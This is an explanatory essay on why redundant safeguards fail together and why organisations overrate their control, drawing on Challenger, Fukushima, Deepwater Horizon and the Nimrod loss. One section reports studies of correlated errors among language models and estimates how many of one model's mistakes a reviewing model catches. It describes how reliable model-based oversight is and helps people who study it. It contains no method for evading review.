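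Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in that argument, but using several versions still helped in their experiment. A single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, while a majority vote among three failed 0.4 times in 10,000. Voting made failure about 17 times rarer, though by the multiplication rule it should have been several hundred times rarer. They acknowledged that they had tested one small problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and that other software might behave differently.

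Testing cannot show whether very reliable systems fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million cases and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a trillion cases, and no laboratory can run enough cases to check that. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level of reliability, and that the other arguments for doing so are too weak.

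### When a backup makes things worse

In all these calculations an extra check still helps, though less than expected. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at American nuclear facilities, as many experts wanted after the attacks of September 2001, could reduce security. He gave three reasons: common-mode error, another name for shared failure; social shirking, in which people leave the work to one another; and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they have a backup.

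Shared failure is the best supported of the three, but the evidence mostly shows extra safeguards helping less than expected rather than doing harm. An extra safeguard does harm only if it adds a new danger, as Eastern's frequent inspections did. An extra guard adds a danger too, because he might help a thief. If one guard in 1,000 would help steal nuclear material, and any single guard could let a thief in, the risk is about 1% with ten guards and nearly 10% with a hundred.

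Flight 855 also offers some evidence of shirking. The mechanics assumed that someone else had fitted the seals. The night shift's general foreman assumed that his foremen had taught the mechanics the procedure, and he didn't know who normally fitted the seals. The manager above him believed the day shift did it. But this is a single case, reconstructed afterwards by investigators, and confusion may explain it as much as laziness does. People would also have to become much less careful to cancel out the benefit of a second check. If 10% of their misses are shared, two inspectors would each have to miss 6.5% of faults before they did worse together than one inspector who misses 1%.

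Overcompensation can easily produce a decline of that size, because managers may choose it deliberately. Supporters of N-version programming presented it as an advantage. Avizienis suggested that combining versions that had not gone through the usual verification might both lower costs and raise reliability. According to Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, someone had proposed buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. These proposals show that the temptation exists, but not how often anyone gives in to it.

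The wider evidence on Sagan's argument is thin. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force as it took on more guards, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. This shows that those mechanisms are possible under the modeller's assumptions, but not that real guards behave that way. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought Sagan had clearly shown that guards, unlike spare parts, affect each other's performance. He added that the same problem arises almost anywhere managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

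Redundancy succeeds most clearly with parts that wear out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that physical wear tends to affect components independently, so spare hardware can make a system much more reliable, but redundancy doesn't necessarily do the same for design mistakes. Redundancy also works well when a disagreement is enough to trigger a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system where two programs controlled the signals, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Such a system is dangerous only when both programs are wrong in the same way.

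### When language models make the same mistakes

Language models have made it much cheaper to produce separate versions of a program, and according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with this approach again. Developers also use one model to review another's work. How much either practice helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

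*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. For human forecasters, the paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their predictions reduces the typical error by 42%. At the models' average correlation of 0.77, the reduction is only 8%. Some of the overlap comes from the questions themselves, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. This affects human forecasters too, but the human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

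The correlations were lower in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tested five models on everyday calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from different companies, had the most similar pattern of answers, with a correlation of 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less similar to most of the others, with correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes, but it does help on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more of their errors.

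That paper also found more overlap among the more accurate models. So as models improve, a reviewing model may add less than its own accuracy suggests. If two models' error rates both fell from 10% to 5%, but the share of errors they have in common rose from 40% to 80%, they would still both be wrong on the same task 4% of the time.

These studies don't all measure the same thing. Two models may agree on a wrong answer because they share a flaw, or because the question has one tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate these causes. Each model answers a set of hard science questions five times, and the researchers count how often a pair gives the same wrong answer. They compare that count with the agreement they would expect based on how strongly the other models converge on the same wrong answers.

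Even a moderate correlation between two models' errors greatly reduces the share of mistakes that one catches when reviewing the other. Suppose one model does a task and another reviews it, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the reviewer catches 90% of the first model's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.38 it catches 56%, and with 0.65 only about 32%. The real figures could be better, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one, and because two models that are wrong in different ways will still disagree. But a reviewer's accuracy when it works alone is a poor guide to how many of another model's mistakes it will catch.

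A developer can measure the overlap directly by giving the reviewing model work in which people have already identified the first model's mistakes. This takes more human work as models improve. If the first model is wrong on 1% of tasks, people have to check about 10,000 tasks to find 100 mistakes to test the reviewer on.

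## Why do organisations believe they have more control than they do?

The federal inspector responsible for Eastern Air Lines knew about all 12 oil leaks before Flight 855, but blamed each one on an individual mechanic. Researchers have four main explanations for this kind of confidence. People overestimate their control over chance. Warnings build up for years without anyone connecting them. Organisations come to accept departures from their own standards, and treat past success as proof of safety. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

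### The seals in Challenger's boosters

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the shuttle. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to keep the hot gas in. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to hold. NASA rated the rings Criticality 1, its category for parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. On Challenger, gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster.

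Engineers had been finding damaged rings for five years. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, report that the primary rings had eroded on 14 of the previous 24 missions, including nine of the last ten. In most of those nine cases gas had also leaked, and engineers had found erosion on secondary rings too. The secondary ring was the backup, but it was made of the same rubber and sat in the same joint at the same temperature, so it was obviously vulnerable to the same causes of failure.

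The Criticality 1 rating should have held up launches until somebody fixed the joint. NASA repeatedly waived this constraint because earlier missions had succeeded. Thiokol suggested treating the matter as closed, although it expected no solution soon. A booster manager said afterwards that the risk of erosion was "accepted and indeed expected", so it no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight.

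### The illusion of control

The American psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" in 1975. She defined it in *The Illusion of Control* as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She predicted that people would become overconfident about a game of chance if it resembled a game of skill, for example by involving an opponent or letting them make choices.

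In her best-known experiment, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Of the 53 buyers, 27 chose their own card and 26 received one that matched another buyer's choice. When the experimenter later tried to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

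The price gap may exist because the choosers liked the card they picked, rather than because they thought they were likelier to win. This line of work has also been hard to replicate. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, whose four replication experiments all failed. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people for *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* and found that having a choice rarely made people feel likelier to succeed, unless it really did improve their chances.

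A related finding has held up somewhat better. Langer and Jane Roth had people predict a series of chance outcomes, and those who guessed right more often at the start thought they were better at predicting. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two repeat studies from 2022. One reproduced the finding, with a smaller effect than expected, and the other gave mixed results.

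Overconfidence may also depend on how much control people really have. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes an experiment that varied how often clicking a mouse changed the colour of a screen. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, and underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time. If the same holds for engineering, officials will most overestimate their control over the faults they understand least. O-ring erosion was one such fault, because it varied between flights and between joints and nobody could explain why.

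Running a space agency is very different from clicking a mouse, though. An overconfident manager has colleagues who can correct him if they know what he doesn't. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers the illusion of control together with a fragmented view of risk. Several teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the danger from the seals, but the organisation never combined what they knew.

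### Barry Turner and the build-up of warnings

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied how warnings accumulate before a disaster, a stage he called the incubation period. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI companies that draws on earlier accidents, summarises his argument that large disasters result from "failures of foresight", in which people overlook early warnings because the warnings don't fit their shared beliefs about what is dangerous and how to avoid it. According to Sedlar and colleagues, he thought such warnings precede nearly every accident, often by a long time, and that an organisation can prevent the accident by acting on them.

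The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued that the parts of a highly complex system can interact in so many ways that some accidents are unavoidable. Challenger fits Turner's view better than Perrow's, because a single known part failed in a way engineers had warned about the night before. But people at NASA had noticed the warnings. They had inspected the rings after each flight, measured the damage and discussed it in formal reviews. It is harder to explain why they stopped treating the damage as a warning.

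### Normalization of deviance

In her 1996 study of the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation she called the normalization of deviance, in which a practice that breaks the standard gradually becomes acceptable because no harm has followed. Engineers find a departure from the design, study it, and conclude that this much is tolerable. The shuttle flies and comes back. At the next review, people compare the new damage with the damage on earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Slightly worse damage then looks like a small change from normal, and if the shuttle survives that too, people come to treat the worse damage as normal.

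Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, gave an example of this reasoning. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, engineers had to cut a ring to a depth of one full radius before it failed. Officials concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman objected that a safety factor is meant to cover loads and flaws the designer didn't expect. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

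NASA also had a mathematical model that predicted the depth of erosion, but Feynman found that it relied on a curve fitted to data from a similar material. Some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high, so real erosion could easily be double the prediction. That error alone would cut the supposed safety factor from three to one and a half, and there was further uncertainty about the gas jet.

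Vaughan also used the term "structural secrecy" to describe how division of labour and reporting lines keep warnings from decision-makers, even when nobody hides them. A specialist gives his manager a summary, the manager condenses several such summaries into one for the next level up, and the doubts usually get cut.

Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines show how widely estimates of risk varied within one chain of command. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of an engine causing a mission to fail at about 1 in 300. NASA management, to whom those engineers reported, put it at 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The Marshall engineers' estimate was more than 300 times their own management's. Structural secrecy could explain that gap, but so could deliberate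 exaggeration, and the figures alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers held an emergency teleconference with NASA. The forecast was for about −1 °C, and they argued against launching because the cold might stop the rings from sealing. They did not have enough test data to say how the rings would behave below 12 °C, and NASA told them they would need evidence for their concern. Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers and withdrew the objection.

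Barkett and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the burden of proof. NASA originally required evidence that a launch was safe, but by January 1986 people who wanted to stop a launch needed evidence that it was dangerous. Nobody had data showing that the rings worked at −1 °C, which was enough to stop the launch under the original rule but not under the new one. The launch had also been delayed several times already, which made another delay harder to ask for.

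Each of the four explanations accounts for part of that evening. Years of measuring erosion had made officials feel they controlled it. Earlier warnings had lost their force because the shuttle had flown with damaged seals so many times. Structural secrecy also affected the outcome. The commission found that the officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had originally advised against launching. The 24 successful flights also seemed to support those who wanted to go ahead.

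### What 24 successful flights prove

Suppose the shuttle had the same chance p of being lost on every flight. The chance of 24 flights in a row without a loss is then (1 − p)²⁴. To find the highest loss rate that is still compatible with such a run at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 11.7%

Even with an average loss rate of more than one flight in nine, the shuttle would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. That run of successes was good evidence against a loss rate of one in four, but it provided very little evidence about the much lower rates that people at NASA were arguing over. According to Feynman, their estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management.

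| Loss rate per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 11.7% | 5% |

After 24 successful flights, someone who had initially thought the engineers and the managers equally likely to be right should have put the probability that the managers were right at only 56%. NASA would have needed 299 successful flights in a row to rule out a loss rate above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and about 300,000 to rule out one above 1 in 100,000.

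Better evidence was available from other rockets. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. He doubled these rates because the shuttle had two boosters. NASA officials replied that the figures came from unmanned rockets, and that on a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

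The shuttle's final record supports the engineers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, which is a rate of about 1.5%. If the true rate had been 1 in 100, two or more losses in 135 flights would have had a 39% chance. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. (Two losses still leave a wide range, from roughly 0.2% to 5% per flight, and NASA changed the shuttle after each accident, so the rate was probably not constant.)

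Counting only losses also ignored most of the evidence from the flights. Feynman pointed out that if the real danger were fairly high, trouble and near failures should appear well before a disaster, and they had. The primary rings had stayed free of erosion on only ten of 24 flights, so managers would have found the seals' record far less reassuring than the shuttle's record of safe returns.

### How people judge a near miss

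A near miss is an event in which luck helped prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. The near-miss and successful managers received similar ratings, and both differed significantly from the ratings of the manager who failed. People who judged this way would have counted each flight that returned with a damaged seal in its managers' favour.

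In later studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. The results suggested that those who knew felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, giving managers an accurate probability may not be enough to make them cautious, because they can accept the number and still feel that the next flight will be fine.

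People underestimate the danger and take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, according to a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (summary reproduced in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). The researchers call this a "resilient" near miss, and call it "vulnerable" when people see it as a disaster that almost happened. An engineer can report a leak past the primary ring as a case where the backup held or as a case where only the backup was left. The first description makes another launch easier to approve, even though the facts are the same.

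Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports studies of floods and hurricanes in which people who had experienced a near miss, both professional risk experts and members of the public, took fewer precautions afterwards. But Dillon's *Close encounters* cites research on Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996, and Hurricane Fran, which followed in the same year. The researchers expected that Bertha might have made people less willing to evacuate for Fran, but found no evidence that it had. False reassurance after a near miss is therefore common but not inevitable.

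### Did anyone knowingly gamble?

In Vaughan's account, competent people at NASA and Thiokol followed the procedures and sincerely believed that the launch was safe, and nobody knowingly risked the crew's lives. In the rival account, which Barkett and colleagues call the "amoral calculator" model, managers weigh the advantages and disadvantages of breaking a safety rule and decide that breaking it is worthwhile.

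Some of the evidence favours deliberate choice. In June 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* reported Feynman's view that NASA had either intentionally misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense. Vice's *How mistakes were made* cites the commission for the claim that managers knew by 1977 that the rings sealed poorly in the cold. If so, the shortage of cold-weather tests nine years later is hard to explain unless managers also chose not to look. The booster manager who described the risk of erosion as accepted also knew that the launch carried a risk, since he said in the same statement that Challenger would be taking "essentially the same risk" as earlier flights.

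But that statement also shows that he wrongly thought the risk was the same as before, although the launch would be far colder than any for which the engineers had adequate data. Vaughan's argument holds even if managers knew about the erosion, as long as they misread what it meant. Even a cynical manager would have had little reason to take a bad gamble knowingly, because the crew included a schoolteacher, thousands of schools were expecting to watch the launch, and a disaster would have done the programme far more damage than another delay.

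Feynman left management's motive open. He wrote that it exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for outsiders or for itself, but also that officials had "fooled themselves" about the erosion. Both can be true, because repeating a figure to Congress makes it easier to believe.

Vaughan's account is the better explanation of the years before the accident, when Thiokol, whose engineers knew the joint best, wanted to close the issue. It explains the last evening less well. Specialists raised a specific objection that evening about the conditions expected the next morning, and managers decided to demand proof. The managers may have sincerely believed that the launch was safe, but they still chose to put the burden of proof on the engineers.

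The disagreement affects what should change. A manager who knowingly weighs the risks will respond to penalties, but penalties have much less effect on one who sees no danger. Extra procedures also do little if he can complete them all in good faith and still approve the launch. He is more likely to change his mind if someone outside the programme can see the raw data and has the authority to block the launch.

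### Can anyone see it before the accident?

A common objection is that people apply the label "normalization of deviance" in hindsight. Every organisation departs from its own rules somewhere, usually without harm and sometimes because the rule was too strict. After an accident, investigators pick out the one departure that mattered and wonder how anyone could have tolerated it. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, from an American association of workplace-health specialists, makes the related point that most people take near misses for false alarms until something bad happens.

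The research literature does little to answer this objection. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for papers on normalization of deviance in high-risk industries and kept 33, of which 14 concerned healthcare. Much of the material was conceptual, 21 of the papers relied on secondary data, and several others were case studies. The reviewers used no formal tool to rate the papers' quality, and only one person coded them. They describe their resulting model as preliminary and untested.

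The review is weaker evidence than Barkett and colleagues suggest when they cite it as consistently showing the same dynamics in every sector. A search for the phrase "normalization of deviance" will mostly find papers by people who think they have observed it. Like accident reports, it will miss organisations where small departures stayed small. The sectors also differed more than the citation implies. Eight of nine papers on the process industries discussed people growing used to risk, compared with three of the 14 on healthcare.

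A few studies in the review did observe ordinary work. Naweed and colleagues (2015) watched and interviewed train drivers and found that they routinely drove some journeys entirely under caution signals. Over time, drivers had also started interpreting signals in ways that let trains go faster, which made them more likely to pass a signal at danger. The researchers could see this without waiting for a crash.

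Dillon and colleagues found that anomaly reports at NASA became less frequent as missions accumulated before each shuttle disaster, and suspected that staff had stopped reporting familiar problems. But reports also fall when engineers fix the problems. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures of the shuttle's main engines in testing and flight, 13 in the first half of the running time and three in the second, and thought many of the faults were probably solved. Fewer reports are a warning sign only if damage isn't also becoming less frequent, and O-ring erosion was becoming more frequent.

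Leaders can also influence whether staff recognise a near miss at the time. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. When NASA's leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project, the organisation recognised near misses instead of counting them as successes.

The main engines are perhaps the best answer to the objection, because they worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Feynman examined them to see whether the boosters were a special case. NASA's certification rule, apparently borrowed from civil aviation, required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time for which an engine was to be certified. Civil aviation counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375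 seconds rather than half that. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Under another argument, only a completely broken blade then counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

Standards had loosened in the same way for a part that had caused no accident. Feynman conceded that flying with cracked blades might be safe, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, and three engines had run for a long time with a few cracked blades. He complained that nobody had established this. He accepted changing a standard when engineers completely understood the fault, but he did not accept a record without accidents as a substitute for that understanding.

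Anyone with access to the flight reviews could have applied that test before January 1986. It would have grounded the shuttle over the O-rings within its first ten flights, but it might also have grounded it over the turbine blades, which never destroyed a shuttle.

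## What did organisations promise before accidents, and how often are such promises wrong?

Feynman could check NASA's claims about the shuttle by reading the flight reviews and questioning the engineers. Someone who lives near a reactor or flies in an aircraft usually has only the operator's assurance and perhaps a regulator's approval. Such assurances preceded disasters at a Japanese nuclear plant, at an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico and aboard a British military aircraft. Investigators later established much of what insiders had known.

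### Fukushima Daiichi

For decades, Japan's power companies and their regulators assured the public that the country's nuclear plants were safe, a belief critics later called the "safety myth". Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), which presents the findings of a parliamentary inquiry, regulators hesitated to write new rules because they were so committed to the idea that the plants were safe.

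That idea rested partly on a judgement that the worst events were too rare to plan for. NISA told the companies they need not consider a station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside power supply and its emergency generators. It then asked them to write the report explaining why they could leave it out. Plans for severe accidents covered internal causes such as operator error but not earthquakes or tsunamis, although Japan often has both.

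In March 2008, TEPCO also submitted an interim report declaring Unit 5 safe under new, stricter earthquake guidelines. NISA accepted it, although TEPCO had assessed only the reactor building and seven of the many other important safety installations. The final reports were due in June 2009, but TEPCO moved the deadline to January 2016 on its own authority. By March 2011, it had made none of the required reinforcements to Units 1 to 3.

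TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used a government assessment of offshore earthquakes to estimate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. The ground around the reactors was 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method further. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre estimate four days before the disaster.

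Japanese courts and investigators disagreed about how much weight that estimate deserved. Criminal courts acquitted former TEPCO executives, partly because they doubted that the government assessment was reliable enough to require a shutdown. The National Diet of Japan's commission argued that managers should act on a risk with an "undeniable probability" before scientists have confirmed the details. That standard seems right for the cheaper precautions, such as putting a spare generator on higher ground, which TEPCO could have done without knowing the exact height of the wave.

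On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 14 metres. The water destroyed generators, pumps and wiring, and the cores of three reactors melted. Staff worked by flashlight from an accident manual with missing diagrams. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. One air-cooled emergency generator survived and supplied Unit 6, and Units 5 and 6 shut down safely.

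### Deepwater Horizon

In its 2009 exploration plan for the Macondo well, BP called an oil spill unlikely and said it could respond, "to the maximum extent practicable", to a worst-case spill of 162,000 barrels a day. The Minerals Management Service, the US agency that then regulated offshore drilling, approved the plan.

BP's evidence included a spill response plan of nearly 600 pages. In Grist's *The 7 dumbest things in BP's spill response plan* (2010), Rick Steiner, a marine professor who had followed the Exxon Valdez spill, objected that the plan didn't explain how to stop a deepwater blowout. The plan was mostly lists, phone numbers and blank forms. Steiner was hardly neutral, since he was on the board of a campaign group, but he turned out to be right about the missing instructions.

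BP was also counting on the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed meant to close a well if everything else fails. An interviewer for Grist (2010) said that BP seemed to have no other contingency plan.

The industry had reason to doubt the device. In June 2010, the New York Times reported on a confidential study for Transocean, which owned the drilling rig. The researchers had found 11 cases in which deepwater crews lost control of a well and activated the preventer. The crews regained control in only six. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 77%, but even 17% is far too high for a safeguard with no backup.

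People at BP also had doubts about the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well. *But, who cares, it's done, end of story*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, takes its title from an email in which a BP engineer concluded that they "will probably be fine".

On 20 April 2010, the rig exploded after the well blew out, and the preventer failed to seal it. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped over nearly three months. Government scientists later estimated that the flow peaked at about 62,000 barrels a day, less than 40% of the worst case in BP's exploration plan.

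*Contingency Planning*, an early review of lessons from the Deepwater Horizon spill, explains that once the blowout preventer had failed, nobody had the technology to contain a pressurised leak a mile down. The rig had held regular fire drills, which probably saved some lives, but neither BP nor the government appears to have run a full-scale test of its spill plans. The presidential commission blamed management at BP, Transocean and the cement contractor, Halliburton (McCoy, 2011, *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause*). It also concluded that neither industry nor government had prepared adequately for the risks of deepwater drilling (quoted in Rusch, *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*).

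### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for every type of military aircraft. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the Nimrod safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed it. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

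In effect, the ministry was assuring itself. The air and ground crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the work, and Charles Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) says that very few of them even knew the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave had led the government's inquiry into the loss of the aircraft, which published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

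The people who wrote and checked the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's executive summary, shows why that record was weak evidence. The manufacturers had installed a hot-air duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning system to it in about 1979, and fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. Only the last 15 years or so of the record applied to an aircraft with all three. The Nimrods were also ageing, and they flew more demanding operations from the late 1990s.

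BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The risk of a fire caused by fuel reaching the hot duct was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately did not disclose how much remained unfinished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard as "tolerable". In November 2004, a duct in the same system ruptured on another Nimrod, which the review says should have been a "wake up call".

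On 2 September 2006, XV230 refuelled in the air over Afghanistan. Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached the hot duct, in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

Haddon-Cave argues that safety cases like this one had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. For the Nimrod, that may overstate the document's effect, since everyone involved already believed the aircraft was safe. The greater harm was probably that the ministry lost its best opportunity to find the fault, because nobody had properly assessed the fire hazard even though it had its own entry in the safety case.

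### Claims that recur

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Fukushima commission, blamed the disaster on Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. The other two cases count against his explanation, because American regulators and British defence officials accepted similar claims from companies with very different cultures.

One such claim is that harm is too unlikely to plan for. But Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that a stated probability holds only if the analysis behind it is sound. Suppose engineers calculate a yearly risk of one in a million, but one such analysis in 1,000 contains a serious mistake that hides a true risk of one in 100. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the engineers are wrong. Similarly, NISA could have been right that a blackout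 was improbable given its assumptions about tsunamis, but the plant would still have been in danger if those assumptions were wrong.

Organisations also treat compliance with the rules as proof of safety. A company that follows a rule is only as safe as the rule requires. In Japan, power companies had been improperly involved in developing the method that the nuclear regulator, NISA, accepted for estimating tsunami heights. Auditors often miss flaws in a procedure because they check whether people followed it. According to Haddon-Cave, a former railway inspector told the inquiry into Britain's Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate.

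Organisations may also trust their last safeguard so much that they don't plan for its failure. BP did this with the blowout preventer. TEPCO had several emergency generators, but most were where one flood could reach them. The Nimrod crew had no last safeguard, because they couldn't reach the fire and had no automatic system to put it out.

The American sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy document" for a response plan that nobody can carry out. In *Mission Improbable*, he examines plans for nuclear meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear war, and argues that they had no chance of succeeding but served organisations and the public as symbols of control. After the BP spill, he told Grist that such documents "let everybody get through the day". In a review of *Mission Improbable*, Guillén (2001) describes planners as trying to reassure various groups that they could handle emergencies.

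Clarke's theory doesn't require anyone to lie. A planner at BP could list real boats, real contractors and correct phone numbers without working out whether they could cope with a blowout a mile under water. The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" also made BP's promise almost impossible to break, because the company could claim that whatever it did was the most that was practicable.

Some plans do work, including the rig's fire drills, which crews had practised in the place where they would need them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling applied the same principle to Arctic drilling. It wanted the government to make sure that companies had demonstrated they could contain and respond to a spill in the Arctic before it decided whether drilling there was appropriate. The nearest Coast Guard base was about 1,000 miles from the proposed drilling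 sites in the Chukchi Sea, and two of the service's three polar icebreakers were out of action, so a plan that assumed a prompt Coast Guard response there would have been a fantasy document.

### Promises that held

The three cases cannot show how often assurances are wrong, and neither can accident reports in general or Boeing's statements after the first 737 MAX crash. Hundreds of reactors and thousands of offshore wells have operated with similar paperwork and no disaster.

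The 2011 tsunami also tested safety promises about other nuclear plants. Onagawa, owned by a different company, was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima, but it stood on higher ground and shut down safely. A study of Fukushima alone would leave out this case, in which the promise held.

An assurance can be false for years before anyone finds out. In 2010, TEPCO could have pointed to nearly 40 years of operation at Fukushima Daiichi without a meltdown. Suppose that 500 plants are officially assured to be safe, but 100 of them have a serious flaw that gives each a one in 1,000 chance of disaster every year. Over ten years, the expected number of disasters is one. If one occurs, an observer who counts only disasters would conclude that 499 assurances were sound, when only 400 were.

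To measure how often promises are wrong, researchers need numerical promises and a complete record of what followed, including the uneventful years. Few industries have both, though nuclear power comes close.

### Predicted and observed core melts

In the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, a team under the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated how often an American reactor core would melt. The team started with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and listed each safeguard that might then work or fail. They multiplied the probabilities along each path to a melted core and added up the results. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

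The world's power reactors have now accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If the estimate applied to all of them, the expected number of melts would be about one. There have been three major accidents in which cores melted: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011. With an expected number of one, the chance of two or fewer accidents is

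e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + ½) = 92%

so the chance of three or more is 8%. The result depends heavily on what one counts. The reactor-years in this table are rounded estimates.

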